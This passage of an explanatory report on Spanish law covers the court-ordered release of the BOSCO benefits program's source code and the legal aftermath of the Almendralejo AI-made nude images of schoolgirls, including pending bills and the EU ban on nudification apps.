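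The state argued that individual applicants can appeal, but an applicant who may prove that one refusal was wrong still cannot show how many others the program has refused for the same reason. The court held that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough either, since only the code would allow an exact comparison between the program and the law. It noted that no independent authority was supervising such programs. It also cited a November 2024 decision in which the AEPD, the data protection agency, classed BOSCO as an automated decision about individuals rather than a lookup tool.

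Civio's role strengthened its case. The court applied a test from a 2016 European Court of Human Rights judgment against Hungary. Under it, a court considers whether the request serves public debate or scrutiny, whether the information is of public interest, whether the requester acts as a watchdog, and whether the information is ready and available. Civio met all four conditions. Spanish law does not require requesters to meet them, however, and gives everyone the right to request information without stating a reason. A widow whom BOSCO had refused could also request the code, though a court might weigh her request differently.

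### How far the ruling reaches

The court held that transparency about automated decisions "may require, on occasion" access to source code, and it ordered the release of BOSCO's code to Civio. Other requests still require a weighing of interests, so the judgment does not create a general duty to publish code or a general right to withhold it. Civio described the ruling more broadly, announcing that it now applied to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

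The law lecturer Diana Carolina Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, describes the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency in a context of social rights and vulnerability. Several features of BOSCO favoured disclosure: the state owned the program, it made decisions by itself without giving reasons, and those decisions concerned help for people in need. A court could weigh disclosure differently if a company owned the software or if the system only advised an official. A request for the VioGén data that the Interior Ministry refused to give Eticas would also face a stronger security argument, because the police use that system to protect people from violence.

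The lack of independent supervision may matter less in future cases if parliament gives AESIA its full powers. It would probably still matter for BOSCO, which falls outside the AI Act and therefore outside most of AESIA's work.

The court also left open whether Civio may publish what it receives. It said an authority could, for example, impose confidentiality conditions, but its order contains none. If the ministry imposed them, Civio could check the code and report errors, but other programmers might not be able to repeat the check.

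### Whether the ministry delivered the code

At the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, the government had still not given Civio the source code, according to the newsroom's *Management Report 2025*. Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026.

The ministry had not delivered the source code by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Civio has published many documents from the lawsuit, including the functional analysis and the test cases, but not the code. This is only weak evidence that the ministry has not delivered it, since a confidentiality condition may prevent Civio from publishing it.

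Delay could reduce the code's value as evidence. In 2018, Civio requested the version then in use. If the ministry has changed BOSCO since, the current version may not show why the program refused a widow in 2019.

### The Galician job-matching system

Civio's next dispute is with the Xunta, Galicia's regional government, over an AI system that matches unemployed people with job vacancies. The Xunta and the Galician transparency commission both refused to share the system's model, and Civio appealed to the region's high court. The two bodies replied that disclosure would cost the Xunta its "return on investment" and create unspecified security problems, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (21 September 2026).

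Civio says the Supreme Court has already rejected the security argument. The court did reject unspecified risks, but the Xunta could still try to prove a particular one. The argument about return on investment is newer. In the BOSCO case, the court considered copyright in a program with no real commercial role. The transparency law's separate limit for "economic and commercial interests" played no part. If the Xunta planned to sell or license its system, it could claim a more concrete loss than the ministry could.

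BOSCO decides whether a household gets a benefit that the law grants it, while a matching system influences which vacancies a jobseeker hears about or which employers see their profile. The Xunta could argue that less is at stake in matching, because nobody has a legal right to a particular match. But a jobseeker whom the system ranks low may never learn of the vacancy, and so would have even less to appeal against than a household refused by BOSCO.

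### What source code can and cannot show

Source code is valuable in the BOSCO case because officials chose the rules and programmers typed them in. In simplified form, the test for the ordinary discount is:

eligible = (income ≤ limit) OR large family OR minimum pension OR minimum living income

A reader can compare each part of this expression with the royal decree. If the program skipped the income test for people on a survivor's pension, the error would be visible in the code. Anyone who could run the code could also test it on invented households and compare the results with those the rules require.

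Even complete code would not reveal every cause of a wrongful refusal. A correct program still gives a wrong answer if the tax agency's record is out of date or the supplier mistypes a name. An auditor would need to follow real applications through the system to find those errors.

The code of a trained model reveals much less. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing its decision rules one by one. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the examples, and those weights are usually stored separately from the code.

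Suppose a model scores jobseekers with the formula S = a × years of experience + b × kilometres from the job. Ana has ten years of experience and lives 40 kilometres away. Luis has two years and lives 5 kilometres away.

| Weights | Ana's score | Luis's score | Higher-ranked candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −0.1 | 6 | 1.5 | Ana |
| a = 0.2, b = −0.1 | −2 | −0.1 | Luis |

The code is identical in both rows, so someone with only the code could not tell which candidate the system would prefer. Publishing two numbers would solve the problem here. But a large neural network can have billions of weights, and reading them one by one would not reveal a rule that anyone could compare with the law.

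An auditor therefore has to test such a model's behaviour, for example by submitting pairs of profiles that are identical except for age, sex or address and checking whether the scores change. The training data matters too, because a matching model can learn past employers' preferences just as VeriPol learned one officer's judgement. The model that Civio has requested in Galicia would be more useful for such an audit than the code alone.

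Releasing a model, however, can expose personal data, because some models retain traces of the personal records used to train them. The Supreme Court found that disclosing BOSCO's code would not affect personal data, but a court could not assume the same about a model.

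## Almendralejo: AI-made nude images of schoolgirls and the change in the law, 2023 to 2026

In August or September 2023, teenage boys in Almendralejo used at least two AI apps to put girls' faces, taken from their social media profiles, onto naked bodies. They shared the images in two WhatsApp groups. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) reports that the juvenile court later found 20 victims, all girls from the town aged 11 to 15. The images looked so real that one girl reportedly swore to her parents that she had done nothing.

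One mother told Reuters that many of the girls had kept quiet because they feared people would blame them, as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Spain*. The mothers filed a joint complaint and the case became national news. The AEPD opened an inquiry because of the press reports, a few days before one of the families complained to it, according to ARA's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025).

Since no court can try a child under 14, prosecutors can only refer younger suspects to the child protection services.

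### The juvenile court's judgment

On 20 June 2024, in judgment 86/2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz found 15 minors responsible for 20 offences of distributing child sexual abuse material, which the Penal Code calls child pornography. It also found them responsible for 20 offences against moral integrity, because sharing the images had humiliated and distressed the girls.

The court gave each boy a year's probation. The conditions included sex education, training in gender equality and the responsible use of technology, and help with any problems the court's specialists had identified. The court also ordered the boys to pay the legal costs and returned their phones after wiping them.

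The boys had accepted the charges, so nobody argued in court about whether these offences cover AI-made images. A defendant in a later case could still contest the point. The judgment does not order compensation for the girls, which surprised Sánchez Benítez, who did not know whether the families had given up their claims.

### The data protection fine

The AEPD fined one of the boys €2,000 in a decision dated 12 September 2025, which became public that November. His family paid €1,200, because the agency reduces fines for people who admit responsibility and pay voluntarily. The decision does not name the town, but sources at the agency confirmed to ARA that the case was linked to Almendralejo.

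The legal basis was Article 6.1 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists the permitted grounds for using personal data, such as consent. The boy had none of these grounds for sharing the girls' faces, and it made no difference that the bodies were not theirs.

Unlike a prosecution, this route does not depend on the victim's age, and it can reach children who cannot be tried in a criminal court. A month after the fine, in a separate case, the AEPD formally warned a 13-year-old boy who had shared a sexual deepfake of a girl.

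Sánchez Benítez suspects that the fine may have punished the Almendralejo boy a second time for the same acts. Spanish law forbids a second penalty, even from a different authority, if the person, the facts and the legal ground are the same. Here the person and the facts were the same, but the legal ground is debatable, since the court punished the girls' humiliation and the agency punished the misuse of their data. The family admitted responsibility and paid, so a court is unlikely to settle the question.

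### The makers of the apps

Neither the judgment nor the fine penalised the businesses that supplied the tools. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered ClothOff, one of the apps used in the case, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority later warned that sharing images made with such services without consent could breach the GDPR and might be a crime.

It is uncomfortable that a schoolboy paid a fine in Spain while the makers of the apps paid nothing. Few of the boys could have produced convincing images without the apps, and any other group of teenagers could use them in the same way. Acale Sánchez and Boza Martínez (2025), in *La imagen ante el Derecho penal*, argue that neither criminal penalties nor damages can undo the harm once an image has spread. They favour more prevention, including sex education, and the involvement of internet service providers,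 which can stop such conduct.

That is a good argument for also pursuing the companies, but it hardly justifies leaving the boys alone. The boys chose to share the images, and the girls had to go on living in the same town. The sentence was also mild, with no detention and a good deal of teaching.

### The same fake image of a girl and of a woman

Spanish law had no offence written for sexual deepfakes in 2023, and it still had none in December 2026. How much this matters depends largely on the victim's age. Suppose that someone makes a realistic, sexualised fake nude and sends it to a group chat:

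| Act | The image shows a girl of 15 | The image shows an adult woman |
|---|---|---|
| Making it and keeping it private | Probably production or possession of child sexual abuse material | No clear offence |
| Sharing it | Distribution of child sexual abuse material, and degrading treatment | Degrading treatment if the harm is serious enough, and possibly insult |

**Child sexual abuse material.** Since 2015, Article 189 of the Penal Code has covered realistic images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, or of a minor's sexual organs if the purpose is mainly sexual. Prosecutors' guidance from the same year treats artificial images like real ones. A fake nude does not automatically meet this definition, so the Badajoz court's findings about the poses in the Almendralejo images mattered. The article does not help adult victims, because it exists to protect children.

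The offence also covers possessing such material for one's own use and knowingly viewing it online, so a pupil who keeps an image sent by a classmate could commit an offence without sharing it. Sánchez Benítez calls the offence extremely broad.

**Degrading treatment.** Article 173.1, the moral integrity offence in the Badajoz judgment, applies whatever the victim's age. Sánchez Benítez considers it the best fit for sexual deepfakes because they treat a person as an object. The Spanish government's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal*, which three ministries produced in February 2026, reports that the Supreme Court has accepted that a single act can be enough if it is sufficiently intense, and that prosecutors need not prove any special motive. The difficulty is that the harm must be serious. A judge might find that it is when an image circulates around a workplace, but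 not when someone shows it to one friend.

**Disclosure of intimate images.** Article 197.7 punishes people who share private images that the victim agreed to record but not to publish. Sánchez Benítez argues that privacy offences do not fit deepfakes, because a false image reveals nothing private. The ministries wrote that sexual deepfakes injure privacy as real images do, though they used this to support a charge of degrading treatment. Sánchez Benítez has the better reading of Article 197.7, which presupposes a real recording, although his distinction would matter little to someone whose colleagues believe the picture is real.

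A fake nude can damage a person's reputation, so some lawyers have proposed prosecuting it as insult. This is a poor substitute because the Penal Code punishes insult only with a fine, and the victim normally has to bring a private prosecution. Sánchez Benítez thinks moral integrity is a wider interest that can include attacks on honour.

He concludes that Spain can already punish people who share sexual deepfakes. Acale Sánchez and Boza Martínez, however, write that there are no clear criminal mechanisms for dealing with these deepfakes. They ask whether the law should protect a person's image in its own right, not only when its misuse harms honour, privacy or sexual freedom.

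The case law does not settle the disagreement for adults. The ministries cite two judgments that combined the two offences, the one from Badajoz and the 2025 conviction in Almería of a man who belonged to 944 Telegram groups that shared child abuse material. Both concerned images of minors, so neither shows that a court would convict someone of degrading treatment for a fake image of an adult. Yet studies cited by Sánchez Benítez find that more than 90% of deepfake victims are women.

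### The bills in the Spanish parliament

By December 2026, Spain had passed none of the bills addressing sexual deepfakes, and the only new prohibition in effect came from the EU.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sumar's bill on AI-simulated images and voices (October 2023) | Not passed |
| Organic law on minors in digital environments (in Congress from March 2025) | Lapsed in October 2026 |
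| Government report on criminal liability (February 2026) | Published, with no legal force |
| Reform of the law on honour and one's own image (July 2026) | Lapsed in October 2026 |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | In force, with a deadline of June 2027 for national laws |
| AI Act ban on nudification apps | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

Sumar, a left-wing alliance, tabled its bill a few weeks after the Almendralejo images became news. The timing suggests a connection, but the bill covered simulated images and voices in general, so the timing alone does not prove it.

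The organic law on minors got much further in parliament. It would have added an Article 173 bis to the Penal Code, with one to two years in prison for anyone who shared an AI-made image or voice recording that realistically placed a person in a sexual or seriously degrading situation. The minimum would have risen to a year and a half if the person used the internet or similar means to make the material accessible to a large number of people. It is unclear whether the members of two WhatsApp groups would count as a large number.

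Despite the bill's title, the new offence would have added protection mainly for adults, because Article 189 already covers sexual deepfakes of children. It would not have punished someone who made a fake image of an adult but did not share it. Sánchez Benítez discusses the bill together with the Almendralejo case but does not say that the case prompted it.

He thinks the offence is unnecessary because it would have had the same maximum penalty as degrading treatment and protected the same interest. He accepts, though, that it might deter some people by showing society's disapproval. Acale Sánchez and Boza Martínez warn more generally against new offences that only express disapproval, because courts then have to work out which of several overlapping offences applies. The three scholars belong to the same research project, so their doubts are not fully independent.

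Article 173 bis overlapped with the existing offence of degrading treatment, but it required an intention to undermine the victim's moral integrity. For degrading treatment, it is enough that the person knowingly commits a humiliating act. A man who said he had shared a fake nude of a colleague as a joke would therefore have had a better defence under the new offence. If courts had treated Article 173 bis as the special rule for deepfakes, it might have made some convictions harder. The intention requirement would also have kept the offence from covering satire, which was a danger because "seriously degrading" material need not be sexual.

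By the summer of 2026, the public argument over the bill was mostly about children's access to social media rather than AI-made nude images. The two governing parties, the Socialists and Sumar, agreed in July to bar under-16s from social networks with harmful content (El Plural, *PSOE y Sumar pactan prohibir el acceso de menores de 16 años*, 2026). *La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (Santos, 2026) presented the bill in September mainly as a social media ban under which platforms would have to prove that they did not use addictive designs.

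On 29 September the members of Congress drafting the final text still expected to continue "in the coming weeks", according to Europa Press' *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (2026). Less than a week later, the prime minister called an early election for 29 November. The dissolution ended 89 government bills and 220 others, and the new parliament will have to restart any it wants to revive, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) and elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) list the minors' bill among the bills that lapsed.

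The government sent its reform of the law on honour to Congress even later, on 7 July 2026, so it will have lapsed under the same rule. The reform belonged to civil law, where the usual remedy is compensation. According to Martínez Collado's *La reforma de la ley del derecho al honor* (2026), it would have made it unlawful to use or share a person's AI-manipulated image or voice without consent. Qué!'s *La ley del derecho al honor de 2026* (2026) adds that the minimum age for giving this consent would have been 16.

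This bill might have helped an adult victim more than the other one, because she would not have had to show that the sender meant to degrade her. The Almendralejo case was at most part of the background to the reform. The reform also regulated true-crime productions, and the justice minister, Félix Bolaños, presented it as a way to give people back power over their own image, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026).

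### The government's case against the platforms

The ministries' February 2026 report cites Almendralejo and judgment 86/2024, but it is mainly about large social networks, and its immediate cause was Grok, the chatbot built into X. The ministries quote an estimate that Grok produced more than three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. They also cite a survey in which one in five young people in Spain said that someone had shared AI-made nudes of them online while they were under 18.

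The Spanish government argues that X, TikTok and Instagram may themselves be criminally liable for letting their systems spread sexual images of minors, and that X may also be liable for offering a tool that can make them. Prosecutors could ask a judge to order the material removed, or to block access to it from Spain, before any conviction.

This theory addresses the complaint that only children have faced consequences for what happened in Almendralejo, but no Spanish court had tested it when the ministries wrote their report. To convict a company under Spanish law, prosecutors generally have to show that someone acting for it committed an offence for its benefit; crimes by its users are not enough. That might be easier to show for an app made to undress people in images than for a social network with many other uses, yet the ministries concentrated on the networks. Their report identifies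 conduct that prosecutors may want to investigate, but it does not create any offence.

### The EU directive and the ban on nudification apps

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires every member state to criminalise certain sexual deepfakes by 14 June 2027. The European Commission proposed the directive in March 2022, before the Almendralejo case, so the case did not prompt it. The offence consists of making or altering an image so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

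The directive protects adults as well as children, but its wording is narrow. A fake picture of a woman standing naked may not count as showing a sexually explicit activity, and sharing it in a small private chat may not count as making it public. Spain could therefore pass a law that satisfied the directive but left out images much like those from Almendralejo. It could also argue that the existing offence of degrading treatment already covers what the directive requires, and then the next government would not need to revive Article 173 bis.

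The ban on nudification apps targets the tools themselves and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus added it to the AI Act in July 2026, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that it had taken effect. The timing suggests that the ban was a response to the Grok scandal more than to Almendralejo, since the Commission had opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, six months before the amendment came into force.

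A company that offered an app like ClothOff in the EU would now be breaking the law even if nobody could trace a particular image to it. But AESIA still has no Spanish schedule of fines to use against the makers of such an app, because the bill that would have given the agency its full powers will have lapsed with the rest. Even with one, it would have to identify the makers, and they may be outside the EU.
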